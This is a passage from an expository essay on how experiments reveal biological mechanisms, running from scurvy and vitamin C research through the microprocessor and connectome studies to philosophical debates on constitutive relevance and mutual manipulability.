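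Holst and Frolich then tested how heating cabbage affected its protection against scurvy. They fed nine guinea pigs wheat bread and 30 grams of cabbage a day. Three got the cabbage raw, three got it boiled at 100°C, and three got it heated to 110°C. The three fed cabbage heated to 110°C died with signs of scurvy after 47, 105 and 125 days. The other six showed no signs of it. So strong heat could destroy the protective ingredient, at least partly.

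Holst and Frolich also tested the opposite theory about acid, that acids in grain and other foods cause scurvy by poisoning the body. They gave 28 guinea pigs chalk, which neutralises acid. The chalk did not protect the animals, but Holst and Frolich were cautious about drawing a conclusion.

The Lister Institute's experiments gave stronger evidence about acidity. Chick reports that 1.5 grams of raw cabbage a day protected a guinea pig, about the same amount as for lemon juice, although cabbage is hardly sour. Since Lind's vinegar had failed, acid seemed neither necessary nor sufficient for protection. Acidity still mattered because the protective ingredient survives better in acidic juice. Researchers also learned that the ingredient could pass through a fine membrane that blocks large molecules, and that heat did not destroy it the way it would destroy a protein.

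Experiments could also mislead. In 1917 Elmer McCollum, a leading American nutrition scientist, and W. Pitz concluded from their guinea pig experiments that constipation caused scurvy. They suggested that orange juice helped because it contains citrates, which are laxatives. Hemilä quotes them calling their evidence "conclusive". Orange juice contains both citrates and vitamin C, so an experiment that only adds or removes the juice cannot show which of the two matters. In Lind's trial, the men given sea water or the paste were also taking laxatives, and they did not recover as the pair given citrus did. That result could have made McCollum and Pitz more careful, though it came from only four men.

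In 1928, while working on another problem, the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi isolated a sugar-like compound from adrenal glands and citrus fruit. He knew very little about it. In 1932 he showed that the pure compound cured scurvy in guinea pigs, and Charles King identified it as vitamin C at nearly the same time. The compound, since renamed ascorbic acid, is an acid, but other acids do not cure scurvy.

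### Why vitamin C matters

Biochemists later worked out much of what vitamin C does in the body. It helps cells make collagen, a protein that strengthens skin, bone, cartilage and the walls of blood vessels. Collagen consists of three chains wound round one another. As cells make these chains, enzymes attach an oxygen atom and a hydrogen atom to many of the building blocks called proline, and vitamin C keeps the enzymes working. Without these additions, the chains do not hold together well at body temperature, so the body cannot maintain its tissues properly.

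This explains why a single deficiency has such varied effects. Gums bleed, wounds heal poorly, teeth loosen and bones break because all the tissues involved depend on collagen. Holst and Frolich had recorded the same symptoms in their guinea pigs but could not say what connected them.

The collagen explanation of scurvy is still incomplete. Hemilä criticises textbooks that mention only collagen, because vitamin C also helps the body make other substances, including carnitine. Guinea pigs deprived of vitamin C live longer if given carnitine, which would be surprising if faulty collagen were the whole problem.

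Biochemistry also explains why the choice of animal mattered. Nearly all mammals make their own vitamin C, but guinea pigs, primates and some bats cannot. A diet that gives a guinea pig scurvy won't give it to a rat. Vitamin C in food is relevant to whether a guinea pig gets scurvy but not to whether a rat does, much as the depth of a cut in a key matters only if the lock has a pin above it. This supports Glennan's claim that organisation makes properties relevant. Researchers could discover the difference between the species by feeding both the same diet, but to explain it they needed to know how the animals' bodies work.

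### How far can experiments go alone?

The case suggests that we can identify the relevant property before we understand the mechanism. Glennan does not claim that the mechanism must come first, but it is easy to read that into the slogan that experiments alone only establish relevance. The experimenters got from whole fruits to one compound without needing to know about collagen. At each step they compared things that differed in fewer respects, such as raw and heated cabbage, or orange juice and a pure substance.

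A defender of mechanisms could reply that the experimenters did rely on a rough idea of how scurvy works. In 1831 the physician John Elliotson compared it to suffocation, in which a healthy body lacks something it needs from outside. This idea encouraged later researchers to look for something missing from the diet rather than something harmful in it. The reply has some force, but the idea named no parts and described no interactions, and other people had equally plausible ideas that were wrong. Luck also played a part. Holst and Frolich were studying beriberi when they found that guinea pigs could get scurvy, and Szent-Györgyi was not looking for a vitamin.

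Experiments of this kind did more than identify which property was responsible. By the early 1930s researchers knew roughly how much of various foods would protect a guinea pig, what heat and storage did to the protective ingredient, and which species needed it in their food. With these facts they could prevent scurvy and predict who would get it. But they did not know how a shortage of one compound led to bleeding gums and broken bones, and more facts of the same kind about other foods, doses and species would not have told them.

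Biochemists learned what vitamin C does to collagen largely through experiments on enzymes and tissues rather than on diets, so experiments can help reveal a mechanism. Those that only change what goes into a system and record what comes out can narrow the relevant property down to a single molecule, but they don't show how the relevant properties work together. To learn that, researchers have to find the parts in between and work out what each one does to the next.

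## Why can many experiments on a complex system still miss how it works?

To find the parts of a mechanism, researchers often remove one part at a time and see what changes. This method can mislead even when there are only two parts, because a system may not fail when it loses a part that matters.

### Two pumps in a cellar

Suppose groundwater seeps into a cellar that has two pumps, A and B. Either pump can keep the cellar dry by itself.

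| Pump A | Pump B | Cellar |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Dry |
| Removed | Present | Dry |
| Present | Removed | Dry |
| Removed | Removed | Floods |

Suppose a cellar has two pumps, either of which can keep it dry. An investigator who removes one pump at a time will always find the cellar dry, just as it would be if no water were seeping in and both pumps were useless. The investigator has to remove both pumps at once to learn that the cellar needs at least one.

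The single removals correctly show that A's presence is not causally relevant to whether the cellar is dry while B is there. But it would be a mistake to conclude that A does nothing to keep it dry. Whether the cellar is dry depends on whether it has at least one pump, and no single removal changes that.

Even the full table does not show how the pumps work together. Both might run all the time, or B might be a spare that a switch turns on when the water rises. The pumps are redundant in either case, but only the system with the switch compensates for a loss by changing what another part does. To find out which arrangement the cellar has, the investigator would have to watch pump B before and after removing A.

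Testing every joint removal is impractical in a large system. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, and removing pairs may not be enough because a part may have several backups. Researchers therefore need some idea of which parts might stand in for one another to choose which combinations to test.

### Repairing a radio

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) imagines biologists trying to repair a radio with about a hundred components. They know nothing about electronics, so they buy many identical working radios and remove components one at a time. One researcher finds that the music stops without a long metal object, evidently the aerial, and names it the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory finds that the radio still plays without the aerial but needs a graphite object. The two groups argue until someone discovers a switch that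 determines which object the radio needs.

Both groups' results are correct, but each holds for only one position of the switch. More removals with the switch in the same position would not have settled the argument.

Lazebnik, who studied cell death, thinks the biologists could repair a radio with a visibly burnt component. If several adjustable components were out of tune, an engineer could fix the radio, but the biologists would probably fail because the problem does not show in how the parts look or connect. Lazebnik attributes the difference to language. A circuit diagram states the key quantities for each component, so an engineer can calculate what the radio should do, whereas biologists' diagrams are mostly arrows between names.

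The story is a satire, and Lazebnik invented the experimental results. Fifteen years later, two neuroscientists ran a real test of the same kind on a computer chip.

### Three games on a microchip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. The chip reads instructions from memory one at a time and carries them out, for example by adding two numbers. Another team had photographed it under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches) connect, and built a simulation that tracks all of them. Jonas and Kording could record every transistor, interfere with any of them, and compare their conclusions with what engineers already know about the chip.

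Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the chip only started them up. To damage a transistor, they forced it to stay on, then checked whether the machine still drew the first frame of each game.

Damaging a transistor stopped all three games in 1,560 cases, two games in 200 cases, one game in 186 cases and none in 1,565 cases. (These add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so one of the counts must be slightly off.)

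Each of the 186 transistors is part of a simple circuit, such as one that adds two binary digits, and the circuit does the same thing whichever game is running. Calling one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor" would therefore be misleading, even though the experiment shows that Donkey Kong cannot start when the transistor is stuck on and that the other two games can. A fourth game that relied on the circuit might fail too, which would surprise somebody who believed in a Donkey Kong transistor but not somebody who knew about the adder.

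The 1,565 harmless transistors are also hard to interpret because the experiment cannot distinguish between several possible explanations. Some may have backups. Others may belong to circuits that the games don't use while starting up, or may be on most of the time anyway.

Jonas and Kording also tried six ways of analysing the chip's wiring and activity:

- An algorithm sorted transistors into types by their connections. It found some real groups, such as transistors that store information, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor.
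- Some transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. Neuroscientists often look for this kind of "tuning" in neurons. None of the five examples that Jonas and Kording present is directly involved in setting the brightness.
- Most pairs of transistors had nearly unrelated activity, which suggested that they worked independently. Larger groups turned out to be strongly coordinated.
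- The average activity of whole regions had rhythms that looked like brain recordings. These were by-products of the computation.
- A statistical method tested whether one region's past activity helped to predict another's. It correctly found that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which stores results. For Pitfall, it missed the influence in the other direction.
- Another method summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns. Some matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading from or writing to memory, but they revealed little about how it carries out instructions.

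The methods found some real features of the chip, but they did not recover what engineering students learn, which is how transistors form adders and registers and how these work together to run a program.

### Was the chip a fair test?

Unlike processors, brains can reorganise themselves after damage, and their neurons are noisy, come in hundreds of types and have far more inputs than transistors. Jonas and Kording accept that we should be wary of generalising from one to the other, but they point out that several of these differences should have made the chip easier to understand. In most animals, losing a single neuron also matters less than losing a single transistor does in the chip, so removing neurons one at a time may reveal even less.

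A blog post, *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017), adds that researchers in the large brain projects assume the brain works like a supercomputer. Researchers who assume this can't easily dismiss the test just because it used a computer.

The comparison between the processor and brains is weakest for specialised parts. A processor can run any program, and the instructions for Donkey Kong are in memory, not in the chip's wiring, so nobody should expect to find a transistor for that game. Animals do have neurons with specialised roles, such as the pair that triggers a fly's escape jump. Jonas and Kording agree that a large mammalian brain has much more specialisation than the processor. The Donkey Kong result therefore shows that a selective effect does not establish a specialised role, but it does not show that such roles are rare in brains.

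Critics can also object that better experiments would have worked. Starting a video game uses many of the chip's operations at once, and checking whether a first frame appears doesn't show how a failed game went wrong. Jonas and Kording concede much of this. If the chip had repeated one mathematical operation, damaging transistors would have been more informative, and researchers who already suspected that it contained adders could have looked for them.

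These changes would probably have helped a lot. But to isolate addition, an experimenter has to suspect that the chip adds and be able to make it do nothing else. Neuroscientists often lack both the right hypothesis and that much control. The study is good evidence against applying standard methods and hoping that an explanation will emerge from enough data, but not evidence that experiments in general can't reveal a mechanism. Jonas and Kording blame only "the approaches they are currently taking".

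### One rhythm, many circuits

Even if researchers fully understand one circuit, another that behaves the same way may work differently. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied this with computer models of a small circuit in the lobster's nervous system. Its neurons fire in three successive bursts, known as the pyloric rhythm.

The models had three neurons joined by seven connections (synapses). Two of the neurons had five possible versions each, and the third had six. Each synapse had five or six possible strengths, from zero to very strong. Prinz and colleagues simulated all 20,250,000 resulting circuits.

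About 4 million circuits, or 20%, produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared the timing of the bursts with recordings from 99 lobsters. They found that 452,516 circuits (2.2% of the total) fell within the normal range for real animals on all 15 measures. These included every combination of the three neurons. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum, so some working circuits lacked a synapse that was very strong in others. The seventh had to be weak, as it is in real lobsters.

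We therefore cannot infer the strength of most of the synapses from the rhythm. Removing a synapse could also stop the rhythm in one animal and have no effect in another, even if both experiments were done correctly. If researchers averaged the results, they might describe a circuit that no animal has. Prinz and colleagues predicted that some mutations would have little effect because other properties of the circuit would compensate.

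Models like these show what is possible but don't show how much real lobsters vary. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether a database of models is a suitable way to measure this variation. There is some direct evidence of it, since the electric current through the membrane of the same neuron can differ severalfold between animals. But a real circuit also has to work when hormones and other chemicals alter its neurons, and this requirement might rule out many of the 452,516 models.

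A more recent set of models supports the main result. The model circuits in *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* all start and stop their bursts in the same order, but seven of their 15 adjustable quantities vary across more than 94% of the allowed range from circuit to circuit.

Researchers can sometimes tell such circuits apart by disturbing them. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives the example of injecting current into a network of rhythmic neurons. This shifts the timing of the rhythm, and the size of the shift can reveal how strongly individual neurons connect. Disturbing the circuit works better than watching it because two circuits with the same normal rhythm may respond differently to a disturbance.

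### When other genes take over

Geneticists often study a gene by disabling it, but this sometimes has surprisingly little effect. One reason is that related genes become more active. Yeast, for example, has two similar genes, CLB1 and CLB2, that help control cell division. *Expression Dynamics and Genetic Compensation of Cell Cycle Paralogues in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* reports that 68% of normal cells had no detectable messenger RNA from CLB1. Messenger RNA is the copy of a gene that cells use to make a protein. After CLB2 was deleted, CLB1 became more active, and the share of cells with no detectable CLB1 messenger RNA fell to 27%.

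Compensation can also depend on how researchers disable the gene. Many mutations leave a gene in place but make its messenger RNA faulty. The cell destroys the faulty RNA, and the fragments can increase the activity of genes with similar sequences. This response is called transcriptional adaptation.

Zebrafish may provide an example. *HoxB-derived hoxba and hoxbb clusters are essential for the anterior–posterior positioning* describes experiments on fish that lacked one group of genes needed for their front fins. Disabling another gene, hoxb5b, with a small mutation had less effect than the researchers expected. When they deleted the whole gene, so that it could not produce faulty RNA, 3 of 120 embryos had no front fins and some others had short ones. Only about one embryo in 16 should have inherited both defects, so 3 is a substantial share of those at risk, though still a small number.

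*Transcriptional adaptation after deletion of Cdc42 in primary T cells* reports that killer T cells, which destroy infected cells, worked better than normal after researchers cut the gene Cdc42. Blocking the gene's protein with a chemical did not improve the cells, and neither did cutting the stretch of DNA that switches the gene on, so the protein probably does not hold them back. The researchers suspect that faulty RNA from the damaged gene altered the activity of many other genes.

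If they are right, cutting the gene was not an intervention on the protein in Woodward's sense, because it affected the cells by a route that bypassed the protein. In the kind of compensation found in yeast, by contrast, a cell turns up one gene because it has lost another gene's protein. That change does run through the lost protein, so the experiment correctly measures the overall effect of losing it. But a small overall effect does not prove that the protein normally does little.

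It is unclear how common transcriptional adaptation is. *Signatures of nonsense-mediated mRNA decay but no evidence for transcriptional adaptation* looked for it in wild yeast and did not find it. Disabling single genes can also help to explain the response. *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation* did this across the whole genome and found that transcriptional adaptation requires the protein ILF3. The method works well for parts that have no backup of their own.

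### Predicting from a wiring diagram

If organisation determines which parts matter, a map of a brain's connections, or connectome, should help researchers predict which neurons matter. A connectome now exists for the whole brain of an adult fruit fly. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) argue in *Connectomes* that nobody could reverse-engineer a microprocessor without its wiring diagram. Jonas and Kording had that diagram and still did not succeed, which fits Kyllmann and Keesey's view that a connectome is necessary but rarely sufficient.

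*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of more than 125,000 fly neurons. Its connections came from the connectome, and predictions determined whether each neuron excited or inhibited others. All the neurons followed the same simple rule for when to fire. The only adjustable number was the strength of a single synapse.

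Shiu and colleagues used their model to predict which of 106 types of neuron would make a fly extend its proboscis, the mouthpart it feeds with. When they activated each type in living flies, the model's predictions were correct for 10 of the 11 types it had picked out and for 91 of the other 95. That is 95% correct overall, but predicting "no" every time would have scored 87%, because only 14 types had this effect. The more impressive result is that the model found 10 of those 14.

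The model also predicted which neurons flies need in order to respond to water. Silencing a neuron type reduced the response for five of the six types predicted to be necessary, but for only one of five predicted to be unnecessary. Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues tested, 91% were correct.

The model also showed redundancy. Silencing a single neuron usually had the largest effect when the taste signal was weak, which suggests that a strong signal can get through by other routes. Living flies also seem to have such backups. According to *Taste quality and hunger interactions in a feeding sensorimotor circuit*, activating any one neuron in the feeding pathway makes a fly extend its proboscis, but silencing single neurons in the later stages did not reduce the response to taste.

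Some of the model's wrong predictions had identifiable causes. Its neurons are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting them does nothing. The model therefore missed a type of neuron that may work by inhibiting an inhibitor. It also missed a type that seems to act through chemical signals that the wiring does not show.

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, extended this approach to the nerve cord, which controls the legs. They kept the earlier model's settings and tested 15 pathways with known roles against criteria written down in advance. Seven pathways passed. One failure was in the escape pathway, where the neuron that triggers a jump did not activate the neuron for the jump muscle. In a real fly, the two neurons also have a direct electrical connection, which the connectome does not record.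 When Minnick and colleagues added this connection by hand, the first neuron activated the second.

Removing parts one at a time can miss their combined effect, as happened in the same model. Smells activated 68% of the neurons in the model's learning centre, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly. To find out why, Minnick and colleagues silenced 11 types of excitatory neuron one at a time. Silencing one type reduced the figure to 50%, and silencing any of the other ten barely changed it. Silencing all 11 together left only 3% active, whereas adding up the separate effects would predict 40%. This result is evidence about the model rather than the fly, since the model's activity was unrealistic to begin with.

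Both groups also shuffled the connections, and their models then performed much worse, which suggests that the real wiring matters. Liu (2026) explains in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* why such comparisons need care. A connectome does not specify how easily each neuron fires, so modellers have to choose these values, and they often choose ones that make the real wiring work. In a model of the fly's learning centre, accuracy was 0.09 higher with one feature of the real wiring than with a shuffled version, but 0.09 lower when Liu allowed only values consistent with measurements from flies. Other features, including the separation of reward signals from punishment signals, kept their advantage under every method of comparison.

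Uncertainty about these values also affects which neurons seem to matter. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) examined 50 models of the fly's visual system with the same wiring but different values learned in training. Silencing the neurons that detect motion largely removed the response to movement in 40 of the models, but not in the other 10. A researcher could not have predicted which result to expect from the wiring alone. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), cited by Dhawan, found that recording from a small, well-chosen set of neurons can often provide the missing information.

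## How can we tell which parts belong to a mechanism?

Most of the neurons in a fly's brain have little to do with feeding, so to explain how a fly feeds, researchers have to work out which neurons are involved. The same problem arises for any system with many parts. Philosophers call the relation between a behaviour and the parts of its mechanism *constitutive relevance*. They want a definition of this relation and a test for it that works better than removing parts one at a time.

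Which parts belong to a mechanism depends on the behaviour being explained. The heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, mainly when its valves shut. The muscle that squeezes the blood out belongs to the mechanism for pumping. The vibrations that spread from the valves to the chest do not, because a silent heart could pump just as well. But the vibrations and the chest wall that carries them do belong to the mechanism for the sound a doctor hears through a stethoscope, and the valves belong to both mechanisms.

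Couch, in *Mechanisms and Constitutive Relevance*, makes a similar point about the eye. Turning light into nerve signals requires the receptors in the retina and their pigments, but not the lens, which only focuses the light. Waste products also drift through the eye, but they contribute nothing to telling colours apart. These cases are easy because we already know how hearts and eyes work, but researchers studying an unfamiliar system need a test for which parts belong to the mechanism.

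### Experiments in both directions

Carl Craver proposed the best-known test, *mutual manipulability*, in the book *Explaining the Brain* (2007). To establish that a part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour, it is enough to show three things:

1. The candidate is part of the system that has the behaviour.
2. Some change to what the part does changes the behaviour.
3. Some change to the behaviour changes what the part does.

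The changes have to be interventions in roughly Woodward's sense, so they must not affect the outcome by some other route.

*Mechanisms without mechanistic explanation* (Weinberger, 2017) recounts one of Craver's examples, in which neuroscientists used two kinds of experiment to discover that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, has a role in spatial memory. In one, they had a rat run through a maze and found that its hippocampus became active. This activity could have been a side effect of running that did nothing to help the rat find its way. In the other, they disabled or stimulated the hippocampus and found that this changed how well the rat got through the maze.

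Each direction guards against a different mistake. If researchers only recorded from parts during a behaviour, they would include side effects. For example, blood flow in the brain changes when people do mental tasks. Craver argued that this change does not belong to the mechanism for the task, because people could still do the task if someone prevented the change. If researchers only disabled parts, they would include background conditions. Someone whose heart stops can't complete a word puzzle, but Craver does not count the heart as part of the mechanism for completing words, because doing the puzzle doesn't change the heartbeat much.

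### Can anyone intervene on a whole?

The main objection to Craver's test concerns the experiments that start from the behaviour. Baumgartner and Gebharter illustrate it in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* with the Mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Cells at the base of the leaf release potassium ions, lose water pressure and collapse. Blocking the cells' potassium channels intervenes on a part, and touching the plant seems to intervene on the whole.

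Causes have to be distinct from their effects. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out that saying a sentence does not cause someone to say its first half. Similarly, the release of potassium is part of the folding, so neither can cause the other. Craver accepts this, and he and Bechtel analyse apparent causation between a whole and its parts as a mixture of ordinary causation and constitution. But on Woodward's theory, if an intervention on one thing changes another, the first causes the second. So meeting condition 3 would show that the folding causes one of its own parts.

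Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that nobody could meet this condition anyway:

1. The leaves cannot fold differently unless something in their cells also happens differently.
2. So anything that changes the folding also changes at least one of the activities in the cells.
3. The folding does not cause that change, because the activities are part of the folding.
4. So the experimenter's action affects the cells by a route that does not go through the folding.

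Woodward's definition excludes actions like this, which philosophers call "fat-handed" because they change more than one thing at once. As a result, nothing ever meets Craver's conditions. If those conditions are necessary for belonging to a mechanism, then no part belongs to any mechanism, and if they are only sufficient, they can't be used to identify any parts.

Woodward later relaxed the definition so that an intervention on a thing may also change whatever makes it up. Touching the Mimosa then counts as an intervention. But in the discussion below Piccinini's blog post *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, the philosopher Beate Krickel points out that to tell whether an action meets the relaxed definition, we would already have to know that the candidate helps to make up the behaviour, which is what the experiment was supposed to show.

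The argument works against Craver's wording, but it would be strange if it also worked against the experiments, since, as Piccinini notes, scientists do them all the time. Craver more likely misdescribed what the experimenters change.

### When only one experiment works

Craver also wrote that a part is irrelevant if neither kind of experiment has an effect. This leaves open whether a part is relevant when only one kind has an effect. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) gives two such cases. One is a person's two kidneys, either of which can regulate the concentration of the blood. The other is a bicycle's bottom bracket, the fixed housing in which the pedals' axle turns. The table compares these cases with the earlier ones and with a bicycle bell.

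| Part | Behaviour | Does disabling the part change the behaviour? | Does changing the behaviour change the part? | Does the part belong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | Finding the way | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bicycle bell | Cycling | No | No | No |
| Vibrations in the heart | Pumping | No | Yes | No |
| One kidney | Regulating the blood | No | Yes | Yes |
| Heart | Completing a word | Yes | No | No |
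| Bottom bracket | Cycling | Yes | No | Disputed |

The vibrations and the kidney give the same results, but only the kidney belongs to the mechanism. So these two experiments cannot always show whether something is part of a mechanism, even when researchers do them perfectly.

Craver and colleagues respond that mutual manipulability was only ever a sufficient condition for relevance, so failing the test does not show that a part is irrelevant. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that Craver used a failed experiment to exclude changes in blood flow. They also point out that he wanted to identify good explanations, which he took to describe all and only the relevant parts. A test that can include parts but never exclude them cannot identify such explanations. The objection seems right about Craver's original aim, although a test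 can be useful without achieving it.

### Between input and output

Craver and colleagues accept that nobody can intervene on a whole behaviour to change its parts, and propose that experimenters start the behaviour instead. Their example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs up when someone touches its head. The touch is the input, the backward movement is the output, and the mechanism is the process in between. Because the touch happens before any neuron fires and is not part of the firing, it can cause the firing in the ordinary way.

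They replace mutual manipulability with three experiments. For a touch-sensing neuron called ALM, the results would be:

- If someone touches the head while ALM is disabled, the worm does not back up normally.
- If someone stimulates ALM directly, the worm backs up.
- If someone touches the head and the worm backs up, ALM fires.

A matching condition also requires ALM to do the same kind of thing, over a similar range, in all three. Brushing the worm's head with a hair makes ALM fire faster, and stimulating ALM hard enough can kill it. But brushing never makes it fire fast enough to die, so these two facts do not reveal a mechanism by which brushing kills neurons.

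On this view, a part belongs to a mechanism when it lies causally between the input and the output, meaning that the input helps produce the part's activity and that activity helps produce the output. The experiments are evidence of this *causal betweenness*. The view explains why the kidney and the vibrations differ even though they give the same results in the table. Each kidney helps produce the right concentration in the blood, even if the other could do so alone, like the soldiers in the firing squad, whereas the vibrations don't help move the blood.

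The bottom bracket is a harder case because pedalling does not make it do anything. Craver and colleagues count it as part of the mechanism because it takes part in the turning of the axle, an event between the pedalling and the movement. Baumgartner and Casini reply that gravity and road friction would then belong to the mechanism too, since they also affect such events. We could exclude them by counting only parts of the bicycle, but Craver and colleagues dropped the requirement that the candidate be part of some object, partly because processes such as the erosion of a riverbank have no obvious object that performs them.

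Restoring this requirement does not seem to bring back the original problem, although Baumgartner and Casini think it would. The problem came from trying to intervene on the whole, and we can require the bracket to be part of the bicycle without doing that. But this solution only works for mechanisms with clear boundaries.

### A part that passes every test

Baumgartner and Casini also argue that a part can pass all three experiments without lying on a working route from input to output. Their example is a set of equations, but we can build it as an electrical circuit. A switch is the input and a lamp is the output. The switch always turns on relay A. What relay B does depends on a dial with three settings:

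| Dial | When is relay B on? | What lights the lamp? | Which experiment does B pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always | A and B together | With the switch on, disabling B puts out the lamp |
| 2 | Only if someone turns it on by hand | B alone | Turning on B lights the lamp |
| 3 | When the switch is on | A alone | The switch turns on B and the lamp lights |

The switch never lights the lamp by way of B. At settings 1 and 2, B does not respond to the switch, and at setting 3 the lamp does not respond to B. But someone who did each experiment at a different setting, without knowing about the dial, would conclude that B belongs to the mechanism by which the switch lights the lamp.

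The example shows that the three experiments and the matching condition are not sufficient as stated. Keeping the dial in one position would rule B out, because B fails at least one experiment at every setting. At setting 3, for instance, the lamp stays on when someone disables B. This is harder to do in practice, because biologists often combine results from different animals and laboratories and may not know which background conditions matter. Baumgartner and Casini recommend a standard method from research on causation, in which researchers block the other routes and check whether the input still affects the output.

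### Is belonging just a kind of causation?

If belonging to a mechanism means lying between an input and an output, it may be just ordinary causation. Weinberger raised this objection to an earlier version of the idea. Suppose X causes Y and Y causes Z. We could call the whole chain C and say that Y is part of C, but that would explain nothing that the chain didn't already. Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, makes the same case against Craver and colleagues, using classic experiments on nerve impulses. These experiments show that some events carry the influence of others, and Şerban argues that they never require us to posit a separate relation of constitution.

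This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that mechanistic explanation is distinct from causal explanation, but it matters less for deciding which parts belong to a mechanism. Researchers who know that ALM carries the signal from the worm's head towards its muscles know that ALM belongs to the mechanism, whether or not philosophers count its belonging as a further fact.

In *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, Kistler (2025) worries that betweenness also eliminates levels. We can replace the worm's backing up with a chain of events in neurons and muscles, then replace each of these with a chain of events in molecules, and so on. This leaves only one long chain at the lowest level, and "neuron" and "worm" are just labels for stretches of it. Kistler thinks this conflicts with scientific practice, because biologists touch and observe whole worms as well as their molecules.

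Kistler's alternative keeps the three experiments but uses them in two steps. Researchers first find the causes and effects of each candidate, using tools suited to its size, such as a probe for the worm's head and an electrode for a neuron. They then combine the results and add a relation of constitution if the candidate is inside the worm and acts between the touch and the movement. This preserves the levels, but the extra information concerns only place and time, so Şerban could still ask what the added relation explains.

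### Regularities and unbreakable links

Couch and Jens Harbecke instead base their accounts on regularities, drawing on the philosopher J. L. Mackie's analysis of causes. For example, a short circuit can be an indispensable member of a set of conditions that together are enough to burn down a house. The short circuit is not enough alone, since there must also be something flammable nearby, and a fire could also start in other ways. Similarly, on their accounts, a part belongs to a mechanism if it is an indispensable member of a set of parts and activities that together are enough for the behaviour.

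The regularity account deals well with the kidneys. A set of parts that includes the left kidney but not the right is enough to regulate the blood, and would not be enough without the left kidney. The same is true of a set with only the right one, so both belong. The account has more trouble with by-products. In a normal heart, the vibrations occur whenever the valves shut, so pumping may accompany a set that lists the vibrations just as regularly as one that lists the shutting valves. To exclude the vibrations, the account has to add something about what would happen if the heart were silent.

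Baumgartner and Casini instead turn the problem of fat-handedness into a definition. They propose that a part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if it is a member of some set that meets four conditions:

- The activities in the set take place within the behaviour, in both space and time.
- Every cause of the behaviour also causes a change in at least one member of the set.
- No member can be left out without breaking this link.
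- The link holds however many other causes of the behaviour researchers consider.

Suppose researchers try many ways of making a Mimosa fold its leaves, and each one also changes something in the cells at the base of the leaves. The best explanation is that what happens in the cells makes up the folding, because this explains why the researchers never find a cause that affects only the folding. Their failure to find one would be unexplained if each cause just happened to affect both the folding and the cells.

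This account includes both kidneys, though perhaps in different sets. It excludes the bottom bracket because the bracket and the bicycle's movement do not share causes. Şerban and Holm (2020) argue in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments* that the account describes experiments on memory better than mutual manipulability does. The account's main disadvantage is that no number of experiments can prove that a link is unbreakable, since the next one might break it. Excluding a part is also difficult, because researchers have to search for a suitable set containing it and fail to find one.

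Piccinini objects that a behaviour and its parts cannot have a common cause that affects them by separate routes. If someone pushes a shopping cart full of groceries, there is a single push, not one for the cart with its contents and another for the groceries. Baumgartner and Casini can accept this, because their definition requires only that the push change both without either change causing the other.

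### Evidence and what it is evidence for

Couch's more basic objection was that mutual manipulability describes how researchers find out that a part is relevant, but not what makes it relevant. Craver and colleagues now agree that these are separate questions. They hold that the results of interventions are evidence that a continuous process runs from input to output, but are not what makes this true. This brings Craver close to the view that Glennan defended with the example of the lock.

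If the experiments are only evidence that a part belongs to a mechanism, other kinds of evidence can support the same conclusion. In *The Confirmation of Non-Causal Dependencies*, Aizawa argues that scientists often rely on inference to the best explanation. In 1953 Horace Barlow reported that certain cells in a frog's retina fire more when light falls on the centre of the area they respond to, and less when it falls on the edge. Barlow proposed that such cells explain why a grey patch looks darker on a white background than on a black one, because light from the white background inhibits them. He proposed this without disabling the cells or recording from them while a frog was seeing the illusion.

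Another of Aizawa's examples is less convincing. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley held the voltage across the membrane of a nerve fibre steady and measured the current through it. The initial current flowed inwards when the surrounding solution contained sodium, and outwards when it did not. They inferred that the membrane was letting sodium ions through, although they could not measure the flow of sodium directly. Aizawa says they did not intervene on a part of the mechanism in this experiment. But taking away the sodium outside the fibre removes the source of the inward flow, which comes close to disabling a part.

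A bicycle's bottom bracket is the clearest example of the difference between evidence and relevance. Craver and colleagues agree with Baumgartner and Casini that a bicycle would not work without the bracket, and that pedalling does not change the bracket. They still disagree about whether the bracket belongs to the mechanism. Another experiment on the bicycle would not settle this, because they disagree about what it means to belong to a mechanism.

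## Is understanding a mechanism more than knowing what depends on what?

People knew that aspirin relieves headaches long before anyone knew how. Headaches and injuries lead the body to make prostaglandins, substances that cause swelling and help signal pain. Two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2, make prostaglandins from a raw material that has to pass through a tunnel in the enzyme. Aspirin blocks the tunnel in both enzymes. This can also upset the stomach, because the prostaglandins from COX-1 help protect the stomach's lining. Knowing this, chemists can look for a drug that blocks only COX-2.

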